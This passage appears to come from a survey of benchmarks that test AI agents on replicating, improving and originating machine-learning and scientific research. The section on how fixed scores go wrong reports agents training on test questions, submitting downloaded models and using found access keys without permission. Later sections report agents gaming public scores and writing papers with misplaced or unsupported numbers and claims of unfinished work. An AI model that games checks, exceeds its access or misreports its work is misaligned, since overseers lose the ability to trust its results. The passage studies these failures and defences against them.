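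With one function missing, the agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 36.5% of the time and the one using GPT-4o 35.3%. With two missing, their pass rates fell to 9.6% and 8.5%. With five missing, most models had pass rates close to zero.

If each function were an independent attempt with a 36.5% chance of success, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have completed two about 13% of the time. The actual drop was steeper. Part of the difference may come from the test itself. With two functions missing, the agent had to match about nine experimental results on average instead of six, within the same limits of 50 steps, 30 minutes and one dollar, and it had less working code to learn from. With one function missing, GPT-4o did almost as well without the paper (34.1%), since it could often infer the missing part from the rest of the program. This suggests that removing only one function mostly tests how well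 an agent reads code. With four missing, GPT-4o failed completely without the paper.

AutoExperiment also shows that code that runs can still be wrong. The agents' first attempts crashed in 69.4% of runs. In 29.1% of runs the agent then got the program to run, but only 18.6% of runs ended with correct code, so more than a third of the repaired programs apparently gave wrong results. GPT-4o did better with more attempts, solving 48.2% of the single-function tasks at least once in five tries. When the model had to pick its own best attempt, it kept only part of that gain.

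*EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contains 461 tasks from 51 papers at two leading machine-learning conferences. The agent gets a research question, an outline of the method and the paper's code, with the scripts that answer the question removed. It must design the experiment, write the missing code, run it and state a conclusion. A model grader compares the design, code and conclusion with a reference taken from the original work, and a separate program checks whether the code runs.

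Kon and colleagues found that an agent using o3-mini met 18.4% of the criteria for design, 20.3% for code and 21.0% for the conclusion. Its code ran on 15.0% of the 420 tasks they checked for execution. The agent got design, code and conclusion entirely right on 1.4% of tasks. When the code also had to run, this fell to 0.5%, or about two of the 420 tasks.

Differences in scoring make the fall look steeper than it is. The figures near 20% include credit for partly correct designs and programs, while the final figure counts only attempts in which every part was perfect, so they would differ even if the agent had no trouble combining the stages. The grader may also have marked down sound experiments that differed from the published one. Still, many of the failures were basic. In 39.7% of cases the code lacked an essential component, and in 29.4% the agent set up the software environment incorrectly.

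### Rerunning published studies

AutoExperiment and EXP-Bench tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and the history of CORE-Bench suggests that the models' scores are out of date. Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) designed CORE-Bench to test whether agents can rerun a study when they have all its code and data. On the hardest version, the agent gets no installation instructions beyond the project's introductory file. It must install the right software, run the code and answer questions about the results.

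The top score on this version was around 20% when the benchmark came out. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which ran many models with the same scaffold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 35.6% and GPT-5 26.7%. Claude Opus 4.5 later scored 42% with that scaffold and 78% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold. Correcting faults in nine tasks raised the Claude Code score to 95%, and the benchmark's developers announced the result in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. In some of those tasks, the agent had used a correct method that the developers hadn't expected. The faults had gone unnoticed while agents were too weak to expose them.

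High scores can also overstate what agents can do. For *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read the logs and found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20, such as an answer already in one of the project's files. They corrected or removed these tasks and added ten new ones. On the revised benchmark, the best agent still scored 100%, and the next four scored 97.4%. Two agents also scored 100% on 19 tasks drawn mostly from engineering and physics.

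So agents can now rerun a typical small study almost every time, which removes one obstacle that used to stop them in longer replications. But the developers chose code that ran in under 45 minutes and asked for only some of each paper's results. The agents were also poor judges of their own success. Nadgir and colleagues asked five of them how confident they were after each task. The agents were right 93% of the time, but their average confidence was 32%. Their confidence was also no better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones. If a prototype had no answer key, someone other than the agent would have to find the failures.

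### What a model grader misses in code

A person would need tens of hours to grade one PaperBench submission, so Starace and colleagues used a model grader based on o3-mini, which costs about $66 per submission. The grader scores each criterion separately. If the code is too long for the model's input, the grader first ranks the files by relevance and reads only the top ten.

PaperBench tested its o3-mini grader against human grading of replications of five papers. The accuracy measure was an F1 score, which combines the share of the grader's passes that were correct with the share of true passes that it found. A perfect grader scores 1, and random marking scored 0.49. The o3-mini grader scored 0.83 overall, with 0.94 on criteria for results, 0.82 for execution and 0.72 for code. Random marking of the code criteria scored 0.45, so on code the grader was only about halfway between guessing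 and perfection. Code criteria also carry the most weight, and agents earn most of their marks on them.

Some of these errors cancel out over hundreds of criteria, but the rest raise the scores of weak submissions and lower those of strong ones, however many criteria there are. Suppose a grader wrongly passes 20% of unmet criteria and wrongly fails 20% of met ones. A submission that truly meets 10% of its criteria would score 26%, and one that meets 80% would score 68%.

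Silent errors are a particular problem because the code usually looks reasonable. In the bird example, a grader could correctly pass the line that caps the penalty at 2, but training would still stall if the agent had left out the warm-up. PaperBench's grader doesn't receive the output of the rerun when it marks code criteria, so it would have to work this out from the code alone. It could also miss a fault in how two files work together if each looks right by itself. For example, if they shuffle the photographs differently, some test photographs can end up in the training set. The execution criteria would also pass, since everything ran. Only the result criteria would be likely to reveal the problem, and failing one doesn't show the cause.

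Graders can rely less on reading if they also run the agents' code, as Kon and colleagues did, but a program with a silent error passes that check too. *PaperBenchX* goes further by deleting all the agent's outputs, rerunning its work and giving credit only for evidence that the rerun generates. For example, a claim that a simulation settled on a stable answer needs a record from the rerun showing that it did. The developers also tested each rubric on correct, partly correct and invalid work before using it, to check that a plausible but wrong simulation would lose marks. A model still judges the points that need expertise, with the reference results available for comparison.

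Other studies check the grader itself. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes a benchmark whose model grader assesses every submission four times and combines the verdicts. The grader has to check that reported values trace back to recorded outputs and that the method in the write-up matches the code. Repetition reduces random disagreement, but a grader that can't detect a certain kind of bug will probably miss it all four times. Comparing the grader's verdicts with human marks can reveal this problem if the marked examples include that kind of bug. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tests graders this way on coding and research tasks, but leaves out ambiguous criteria and those with little evidence, so graders may do worse in ordinary use.

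### When the idea is known to work

Replication tests whether an agent can fill the gaps in an idea that is already known to be good. All of PaperBench's papers passed peer review and stood out at a major conference, and the developers of the other benchmarks mostly checked that the original code gave the published results. An agent that never questioned whether an idea was good would therefore score almost as well on these tests as one that did.

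The paper also helps with debugging. If the paper on the capped loss reports 78% accuracy and the agent's version gets 60%, the agent knows it has probably made a mistake and should look for it. AutoExperiment removes the published numbers, but the agent still has good reason to believe that the method works. Someone trying the cap for the first time wouldn't have that assurance, so 60% could mean that the code has a bug, that the cap needs a different value, or that capping the loss is a bad idea, and each of these calls for a different next step.

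Assessing whether published work holds up is a little closer to that kind of judgement. *PaperRepro* (2026) tested agents on 112 cases that involved assessing how reproducible a social science paper's results were. The best system was right in 50.9% of cases overall and 33.3% at the hardest level. Some of those failures came from trouble running the code. The task is also narrower than judging an idea, since a paper's results can be reproducible even if its idea is poor.

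## Improving a working solution against a score

An agent trying to beat a score has to choose its own ideas, whereas in a replication test someone else has chosen the idea. The agent usually learns within minutes or hours whether an idea was good. A bad one does little harm, because the agent can go back to the previous version and try something else.

### Starter, budget, verifier and reference

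Most of these tests give the agent a starter solution and a budget of time, computing power or money. A verifier scores the agent's work, for instance by its error rate or running time, and the designers compare the final score with that of an expert reference solution. In the bird example, the budget might be 12 hours on one graphics processor. The agent could measure accuracy on development photographs as often as it liked before the verifier scored its final version on hidden ones.

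Suppose the starter gets 40% of the photographs wrong, the expert's version 30% and the agent's 28%. The normalised score is

$$\frac{E_{\text{starter}} - E_{\text{agent}}}{E_{\text{starter}} - E_{\text{expert}}} = \frac{0.40 - 0.28}{0.40 - 0.30} = 1.2,$$

where $E$ is the error rate. A score above 1 means the agent beat the expert. Scores can also be negative, since an agent can make a program worse. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MLRC-Bench*, a set of seven research competitions, allows for both negative scores and scores above 1.

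The formula is sensitive to how much the expert improved on the starter. If the expert had only reduced the error to 0.39, the same agent would score 12, and one such task could dominate an average. Some designers therefore count how often the agent beats the expert, which avoids the problem but doesn't show how large the wins are.

Agents did well on such tests early on, at least over short periods. METR's RE-Bench (2024) compared them with human experts on seven machine-learning research tasks. With two hours each, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. But the experts gained more from extra time, scoring slightly higher than the agents at eight hours and about twice as high when both got 32 hours in total. OpenAI's MLE-bench (2024) used 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. The best agent scored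 well enough for at least a bronze medal in about 17% of them. Researchers now often run a subset of 22 competitions, as *CLEAR* (2026) does, because it takes about a quarter of the resources.

*Automating ML for Science* (2026) still comes to much the same conclusion, that agents can match or beat experts on short, well-defined tasks but fall behind over longer periods. The newest results are much better than this suggests, though they don't quite contradict it.

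### Beating established methods in science

Xuan (2026), in *REE*, gave agents 100 open-ended problems from active research in 23 scientific domains, each reviewed by specialists in the field. The agent had up to 12 hours to improve a working starter solution. The study then scored the result on the same scale as an established expert solution tested under comparable conditions. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the expert solution on 86% of the problems and GPT-6.1 Sol on 81%, with wins in all five broad areas the problems covered.

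The agents could use development data while they worked, but their final scores came from hidden test cases, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026). GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.7 won on 67 and 61 problems. Opus 5.5 was more than five points ahead on 72 problems, which made up most of its wins.

Each agent attempted each problem only once, so the ranking at the top is uncertain. If two equally good agents got different outcomes on five problems, one or the other would win all five by chance about one time in sixteen. The finding that both leading agents usually beat the expert solution is much more certain.

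The agents in REE beat fixed expert solutions, so the test can't show what the developers of those solutions would have achieved with another 12 hours and the same starter code. In RE-Bench, the experts also worked under a time limit and could use the extra hours. Xuan also found that the two leading agents overtook REE's expert solutions within the first two hours on average. This fits the earlier pattern of agents doing best at the start, and it leaves open whether people would still catch up later.

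The agents' best solutions mostly adapted or combined methods established in the field. On the bird problem, an agent might clean the labels with one published technique, cap the loss with another, and average the predictions of several classifiers. These solutions are weak evidence that agents can come up with a new method, although plenty of published research also adapts or combines known methods, and choosing well among hundreds of them takes expertise.

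*AutoRSE* (2026) sorted 4,425 experiments by agents that were improving recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. Over 80% were engineering work such as tuning parameters or combining models. Only 8.3% changed the algorithm substantively, and 1.0% changed the objective function, the category that would include the capped loss. These percentages don't measure how much each kind of change helped, and one good loss function can improve a system more than trying fifty learning rates. Human engineers also spend much of their time on tuning. Every combination of model and scaffold showed the same preference for engineering work, so it probably isn't specific to one model.

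*FrontierCS 2* (2026) uses a tougher reference. It takes 48 computer-science papers with published code and deletes the code for each paper's main contribution. The agent starts with the remaining code and has to beat what was deleted. Opus 5.5 did best of 12 agents, passing in 58% of its runs, well below its 86% on REE. This may be because a result good enough to publish is harder to beat than an established method, but the problems also differ in many other ways, so the comparison is loose. Contamination matters less here than in most tests, since an agent that remembered the deleted code perfectly would only equal it.

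### Agents that train language models

A newly trained language model, called a base model, can continue a text but is poor at answering questions. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further, a stage called post-training. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can do this alone. In each run, an agent had 10 hours on one powerful graphics processor to raise the score of one of four small base models on one of seven tests of ability.

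This comes closer to building a prototype than the tests above, because the agent gets no starter code or training data. It has to find data, write the training program, debug it and manage its time. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 collected 203,178 programming examples and started to train a model on all of them. The command timed out after 5 hours and 43 minutes, with training 38% complete. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, finished a training run, and supplied a missing file that the model needed to load. It then used the remaining time to train again on 30,000 examples. The trained model's score on the programming test rose from zero to 37.3%, and the run cost $4.62 in fees for using Claude.

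Giving up on the full dataset was sensible, but the timeout had made the need for a change obvious. A person who had estimated the training time beforehand would have saved more than half the budget.

The best agent at the time, using Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the developers' own assistant versions. The table shows where the scores differed. "With examples" means that Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples before the question and did no training.

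| Test | Base model | Base model with examples | Trained by Opus 4.6 agent | Developers' version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| School mathematics | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Programming | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Graduate science questions | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
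| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |

On most of these tests, 10 hours of training achieved about as much as putting a few examples in the prompt. Base models often fail because they don't answer in the required format, and showing them the format fixes much of that. The exception is function calling, where agents sometimes beat the model's developers. One agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89%, against 67% for Google's own version. But Google had built a general-purpose assistant, while the agent could improve its score on one test at the expense of all other abilities.

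Later agents did better. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 36.5% with *Qwen3-4B*, one of the four base models, compared with 44.8% for the official version. The agent was again ahead on function calling and far behind on creative writing, where it scored 13.6% against 49.2%. In *RSIGym* (2026), six agents each tried to improve a larger base model on five tests. They succeeded in 29 of the 30 cases, and in the other the score fell by one percentage point.

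The strongest current agents also compete with the tools that professionals use. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) has six tasks that cover much of the work of building an AI agent, from training a language model to running it for customers. Opus 5.5 matched or exceeded the human-built reference on all six. It was also the only agent tested to write a scaffold that outscored Claude Code, by 0.468 to 0.438.

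In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed quality in the shortest time. In 2025, researchers at Meta built 19 tasks from the competition's history. In each task, they gave an agent the code for one record and asked it to reach the next. Agents at the time struggled even when they were given a description of the improvement.

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released a much simpler setup called autoresearch. An agent edits a single training file, trains a small model for five minutes and checks the validation loss. It keeps the edit if the loss has fallen, restores the old file if it hasn't, and repeats. Because each test was so short, Karpathy's agent could try roughly 700 edits in about two days, even though only about 20 of them helped. Together, those 20 cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a language model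 from 2019, by 11%.

Anthropic used a larger version of such a loop on the AI safety problem of training a strong model when the only labels come from a weaker one. A method's score is the share of the performance gap it closes between the weak model and a properly trained strong one, so this is a normalised score with the weak model as the starter. Anthropic's researchers had reached 0.23 after a week of tuning known methods. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel and sharing their findings, reached 0.97 in five more days. Despite this score, the agents only partly solved the problem Anthropic cared about. Their best method scored 0.94 on new mathematics problems but only 0.47 on coding, and it brought no significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on a production model.

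### When each experiment takes half a year

All these agents could try an idea, see the result and try again many times a day. Physical experiments are often slower, and some can't be repeated. *SlowLab* (Ding and Feng, 2026) simulates a greenhouse with four compartments to see what happens when trials are scarce.

The agent runs the greenhouse for one simulated year. For each crop it fixes six settings, such as the day temperature and the hours of extra light. The crop then occupies its compartment for 180 days, so there is room for about eight crops in the year. During that time the agent can't change the settings. It can only let the crop grow or destroy it. The type of plant, the details of the building and the prices differ from site to site, and the agent never sees most of them. At the end it recommends one set of settings, and a private verifier computes the profit per square metre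 in three other years of weather.

Ding and Feng compared three low-cost language models with Bayesian optimisation, a standard statistical method for expensive experiments. The method fits a curve to the results so far, estimates the profit and uncertainty for untried settings, and picks the most promising to try next. The results below are averages over 48 sites, in euros per square metre.

| | Before any experiment | After one year | Gain |
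|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation | 29.34 | 33.62 | 4.28 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 28.35 | 29.62 | 1.27 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 26.86 | 28.90 | 2.05 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 25.36 | 28.02 | 2.65 |

After a year of experiments, the three agents ended up close to the 29.34 euros that a standard grower's setting earns without any experiments. The optimiser started from that setting, which the agents didn't have. The difference in starting point accounts for about 4.0 euros of DeepSeek's 5.6-euro deficit to the optimiser but only 1.0 of GLM's 4.0, so GLM's deficit came mostly from its choice of experiments.

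In at least 94% of campaigns, the agents also waited for the first batch of crops to finish before planting another, although they could have left a compartment free and planted it mid-season based on early measurements. This probably isn't why they lost, because the optimiser did stagger its crops and gained nothing from the measurements either. The agents did not misread their results either. When Ding and Feng used other methods to make the final recommendation from the same evidence, it was not significantly better.

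Language models may still be able to plan slow experiments. The models tested were cheap, at 5 to 8 cents for a pair of campaigns, and DeepSeek ran with its reasoning switched off. The optimiser had been prepared on other simulated greenhouses and needed that preparation to do well, since an earlier, plain version fell 7.30 euros below the standard grower's setting in a pilot. The gap also shrank when Ding and Feng assumed more heat exchange between neighbouring compartments, and for MiMo it vanished. Still, SlowLab removes an advantage that agents have almost everywhere else, which is the chance to make many quick attempts. Karpathy's loop tried about 700 edits to find 20 improvements, and a grower with eight crops a year can't run that many trials.

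### How a fixed score goes wrong

An agent can raise a score by luck, without cheating or improving anything. Suppose it tries 40 versions of the bird classifier, each with a true accuracy of 77%, and measures each on 1,000 photographs. Chance alone moves each score by about 1.3 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the highest-scoring version would look nearly 3 points better than it is. The real effect is smaller because similar classifiers fail on many of the same photographs, but an agent that keeps whatever scores highest will still collect some lucky results along with real improvements.

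Other ways to raise the score do break the rules. An agent may find the answers, or exploit a weakness in the verifier so that it accepts work it should reject. Rank and colleagues saw agents train on the test questions and submit a downloaded assistant model instead of training their own. Some used access keys they found to generate training data without permission.

The main defence is to score the final version on hidden data, as MirrorCode does. This also removes most of the benefit of lucky results. FrontierCS 2 gives the agent a development-set score for every version it submits, but grades only the last version on a separate, private set. Designers also prevent the agent from accessing the verifier's code and, as in PaperBench, rerun the submission on a clean machine. In PostTrainBench, a model grader checks for cheating, and flagged runs get the untrained model's score. *Automating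 ML for Science* describes a benchmark that audits the record of every run in a separate stage.

The same separation of public and private scores can influence how agents behave. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let one agent rewrite the code of another for eight days. The agent being rewritten saw only public scores on its tasks, while the system kept a rewrite only if private scores went up. It kept seven of 99 rewrites. On a kind of task not used in the selection, writing fast code for graphics processors, the rate of gaming fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for a version that people had developed over two years. Srikanth and colleagues had not selected for honesty, but gaming the public score did not help a rewrite get selected. A rate of 32% is still far too high to accept an agent's numbers without checking them.

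Verifiers need testing too. The system in *Infinity Machine* (2026) picks its own open problem and writes its own verifier, which seems risky. Before the system relies on the verifier, a fresh agent tries to construct wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. Later, another agent, which never sees the verifier, writes a second checker and runs it on the best solution. These checks should catch many mistakes, though agents that run on the same model may miss the same ones.

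None of this helps if the hidden examples share the flaws of the visible ones. If every photograph of one bird species came from the same camera, a classifier that recognised the camera would do well on the hidden photographs but fail in another forest. *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler* (2026) found this kind of failure when agents built models to predict machine faults. The models fitted the way the data had been collected along with everything else, and the agents could check them only against what was visible in that data. The agents recognised most of the datasets from the documentation, but the published methods they knew did not carry over well.

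### How much of research is improving a score?

One can read these results as direct evidence about research. Lowering the error of a forecast or the resources a computation uses is real work that people spend careers on. REE's problems came from active research, and an agent that beats the established method in two hours has done work that its users would otherwise pay a specialist to do. Small gains are worth a lot at scale. In Singularity-Bench, the software Opus 5.5 wrote for running a language model earned $11.52 per hour of processor time, compared with $8.18 for SGLang, a widely used program.

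The opposing view is that most of the hard work was done before the agent started, because someone had already picked a problem worth solving, decided what to measure, gathered the data and written a working program. GPT-6.1 Sol's entry on the same Singularity-Bench task shows how much the choice of measure matters. It earned $9.70 an hour, also more than SGLang, but the slowest tenth of requests waited at least 24.3 seconds for the first word of an answer, twice as long as before. That may not be progress for users who need a quick reply.

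An agent can also get a respectable score without producing a working design. *PhysDesignBench* (2026) tested agents on 26 physics engineering tasks, 16 of which asked for a design. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average normalised score, at 0.474. It produced a valid design for all 16 design tasks, but only two of those designs met the engineering requirements.

FrontierML, from the startup Synthetic Sciences, comes closest to testing the objection, because the agent must decide for itself how to measure progress. The agent gets an open research problem, 12 hours, powerful graphics processors and a library of papers and datasets. It designs its own experiments and metrics and decides how far to trust them. A hidden evaluation scores the result only at the end. None of the five models tested reached the high-performance level on any of the 25 challenges, according to Radar Digital's *FrontierML*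 (2026). The best, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 0.523. Opus 5.5, which beat the experts on most of REE, came second.

The challenges are very ambitious, so this may be weaker evidence than it looks that choosing the measure is the hard part. One challenge is to pre-train a language model without backpropagation, the method used to train nearly all neural networks. An agent could easily fail at that even with a perfect measure of its progress. A fair comparison would set the same problems twice, once with a verifier available during the work and once without.

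Each view is right about some projects. Where a score is easy to compute and measures what matters, current agents can often improve on expert work, so they can do that part of research alone. The opposing view is stronger for a new idea, because a prototype is supposed to show whether the idea works, and someone has to decide what would count as showing it. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, also answers no so far, based on early evidence from a test of innovation. Sometimes the decision is easy, as with the capped loss, where accuracy on correctly labelled photographs is an obvious measure. But an agent told only to raise that accuracy might average ten ordinary classifiers, beat the expert and stop, without showing whether capping the loss was a good idea.

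## Open research questions judged by specialists and reviewers

An agent that is given only a question has no score to improve, so someone else has to judge its answer. Researchers have mostly used three kinds of judge: specialists who have studied the same question, model graders that apply conditions set by specialists, and anonymous reviewers for scientific conferences. Agents have done badly with specialists and model graders. They have had a few successes with conference reviewers, but these are hard to interpret.

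### Two questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues call their method a shadow evaluation. They used two papers submitted to the 2026 round of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. An agent worked on each paper's central question without seeing the paper, and the paper's human authors then graded the agent's version as they would a conference submission.

One question was about the "personas" of language models, which are stable patterns of behaviour such as being cheerful or cautious. The agent had to find out whether a persona breaks down into separate traits that one can control by editing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The other question was about models such as TabPFN, which fill in a missing column of a table from labelled example rows. Their accuracy can fall without warning when new data differ from the examples. The agent had to design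 an alarm that detects these drops without knowing the right answers and ignores harmless changes in the data.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw. It had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented graphics processors and access to the open web. It could have its drafts reviewed by a subagent that saw only the finished paper, and by three outside AI reviewing tools.

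David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute gave the persona paper 2 out of 6, a "reject". Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto gave the TabPFN paper 1, a "strong reject". Both reviewers were confident. The highest mark on any criterion was 3 out of 4, for the persona paper's originality.

The agents handled the engineering well. They searched the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. When four rented machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, the TabPFN agent found the cause and fixed it. Later, when a repeat of its experiments on another model seemed to overturn its main finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. Before the runs, nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve, but none did. The agents also produced a few minor findings that interested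 the reviewers. For example, training a model on only the style of misaligned answers did not make it misbehave more broadly.

### Five ways the research failed

Kirgis and colleagues trace the rejections to five failure modes, including poor judgement about what a publishable paper needs. The persona agent, for example, picked its five main traits by hand and trained the model on text full of words typical of each trait. It then measured each trait mainly by counting such words. A model could score well by picking up vocabulary alone, and Africa called the measure weak and potentially circular.

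The agents also lacked creativity in responding to criticism. Their reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections that Africa and Nguyen raised later. The TabPFN agent went through ten rounds of review and revision, and each ended in a "weak reject". The agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims, when the papers needed a stronger experiment or a different way of posing the question.

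Project-level backtracking was another weakness. Within fourteen hours, the TabPFN agent had considered six approaches and ruled them all out. It then argued that no alarm of the kind requested could exist and never changed course again, although it had about 110 hours left. Nguyen called this "proof by example", since a few failed attempts can't establish that every attempt would fail. The instructions may have encouraged this reasoning, because they required a paper and gave the agent no way to report that it had found nothing.

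The agents also judged their time and budget poorly. The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, though they could check the balance at any time. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text written by people, who work far more slowly.

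The last failure mode is instruction drift, in which an agent acknowledges a rule early on and later ignores it. NeurIPS allows nine pages, but both papers ran to a tenth, so the conference would have rejected them without review. Each agent also had one prepaid review from the strongest outside tool, but only one agent used it. During a run of several days, the scaffold has to condense the record repeatedly, and instructions can get lost.

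These labels describe failures better than they explain them. Settling on a method five hours into a planned 42 could count as poor judgement, poor resource awareness or drift. The study's coauthors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or could not let go of an early belief.

### How much weight two rejections can bear

People intervened three times. They patched a fault in OpenClaw that crashed the sessions, and they asked for a rewrite because the prose was hard to follow. They also extended the five-day deadline by 24 hours after the agents had submitted drafts that their own reviewer rated below acceptance. The persona agent used the extra day for a nine-hour test of a new method, which failed. Strictly speaking, neither paper was an unassisted result, but all three interventions helped the agents, so they can't explain the rejections.

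The OpenClaw fault did set the agents back, because each restart wiped some of the context they had built up. This happened 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the persona run. To check the scaffold's effect, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own coding scaffold. This agent found and used a real dataset that had shifted over time, whereas the first had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. Its experiments were still too small to settle the question, and it contributed nothing new. It also misjudged its budget, in the opposite direction from the first agent. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left, and kept only a few hundred dollars of that for writing the paper.

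The failures therefore don't seem specific to one model or scaffold. In an earlier experiment, a similar OpenClaw agent had built and shipped an iOS app. But two questions are a very small sample, and the models tested are no longer the strongest. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

The judges were not independent of the study. Africa and Nguyen are among its coauthors, knew that an AI had written the papers, and had already answered the same questions in their own way. In their essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), two members of the core team, acknowledge their known position that AI is unlikely to improve itself without human researchers soon. They would like "adversarial collaborators", people who disagree with them, to join future studies.

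However, many of the reviewers' objections don't depend on their outlook. Anyone can confirm that the persona paper had no plots of its results in the main text, or that the TabPFN agent wrote its own approximation of a rival method whose code was public. Bias might have lowered these papers' scores by a point, but it seems unlikely to have reduced two acceptable papers to a 2 and a 1.

It is less clear what the rejections imply for the speed of AI research. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the work agents can't do will limit how fast research goes. If agents made half the work a hundred times faster and left the other half unchanged, research would go only about twice as fast. They concede that nobody yet knows how much progress depends on open-ended questions and how much could come from improving measurable scores.

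### Follow-up papers for working scientists

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested more questions and newer agents in *Into the Unknown*. They recruited ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to 15 papers in fields such as plasma physics, quantum computing and materials science. None of the follow-ups had a known published counterpart. Some asked for a better method, such as one that reconstructs a function from fewer measurements. About half were exploratory questions, such as how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails, and the agent had to work out which experiment would answer them.

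The agent received the original paper with its code and data, and had to submit a new paper with code and logs. It also received every condition its work had to meet, so hidden expectations can't explain a failure. It had no time limit. When the agent stopped, the scaffold relaunched it, up to five times, to inspect its work and continue.

A model grader then applied three checks. The integrity check tested whether the paper described the work truthfully. The reported numbers had to trace back to the logs, the code had to implement the method in the text, and the agent had to have run the experiments it described and kept the test data out of development. The completeness check covered required files, such as a plan written before the evaluation. The sufficiency check applied the scientist's own conditions for success.

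None of the 135 papers from nine agents passed all three checks, and 114 failed on integrity. The last column of the table combines the completeness and sufficiency criteria.

| Agent | Integrity criteria met | Papers meeting all of them | Papers meeting at least 90% | Other criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 11 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 84% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 4 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 80% |
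| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 6 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 75% |
| Six others | 54–67% | 0 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 44–71% |

As with ProgramBench, the zero result is partly due to an all-or-nothing rule. Inadequate files or records were enough on their own to fail 128 papers. But 83 papers also missed scientific targets that the scientist had set, and the six weaker agents would have failed the integrity check even under a much more lenient rule. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 90% on the scientist's conditions for success in four of 15 papers, but never reached 100%.

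All the agents had more time available, but they stopped well before the limit, as in the shadow evaluations. GPT-6 Astra, the best agent, was also the fastest, with a median run of 1.3 hours according to *Beyond fabrication*, which re-analysed the results.

Lee and colleagues checked the grader by asking the scientists to review three of the AI papers for each original. The grader's verdict matched all 41 of the scientists' criticisms about whether a paper had met its goal. Among the criticisms that the rubric covered, it matched about 80% of those about major weaknesses that a journal reviewer would raise and about 69% of those about scientific quality and impact. A rubric of this kind can therefore establish that a paper lacks something the scientist requires, but it is a much weaker guide to whether the paper is good science. The comparison starts from faults that the scientists found,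 so it provides little evidence of how often the grader finds faults that aren't there.

### False reports and misplaced numbers

Lee and colleagues describe the 114 failing papers as "not honest". The most common problem, in 90 papers, was a mismatch between the paper and its code. In 85 papers, the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 reported work that the agent had not completed. Only two presented hard-coded results as if the program had computed them.

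Outright invention thus seems to be rare, and *Beyond fabrication* supports this. It labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers by hand and found 53 results that the agents' files did not support. In 47 of those cases, the number was in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. After adjusting for how the claims were sampled, the paper estimates that about four in five unsupported results are of this kind. One agent reported a standard deviation as if it were an average error. Another reported a hardware cost of 1.57 that matched only a line recording how many seconds a step had taken. The remaining six numbers had no source in the files, though an agent may have computed some of them without saving the result.

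In the bird example, this would be like putting the ordinary classifier's accuracy in the row for the capped loss. A reader who searched the files for the number would find it and might accept it. Such a search accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers in the labelled samples. An automatic check that also compared the words around each number with the labels in the result files was far more reliable, and 78 of the 85 numbers it certified were correct. But it could certify only about a quarter of all results, and most of the rest were also correct.

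Even if numbers are misplaced by accident, the write-up no longer shows whether the idea works. The hand-labelling also covered only numbers, not claims that work was finished, which can also be wrong. In one run, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but its launch program included them at only one. The agent then built its completion check from the launch program's list, so the check showed 41 of 41 runs complete even though four planned experiments were missing. The agent kept relying on the check in later reviews.

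### Why the shadow papers looked cleaner

Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code of their runs and found no significant misreporting. If anything, the agents dropped attractive claims in favour of negative results. The agents' code could reproduce every result in the papers. By contrast, 114 of the 135 papers in Lee and colleagues' study failed the integrity check. The choice of model can't explain the difference, because Claude Opus 4.8 wrote both of Kirgis and colleagues' shadow papers and all 15 of its papers for Lee and colleagues failed.

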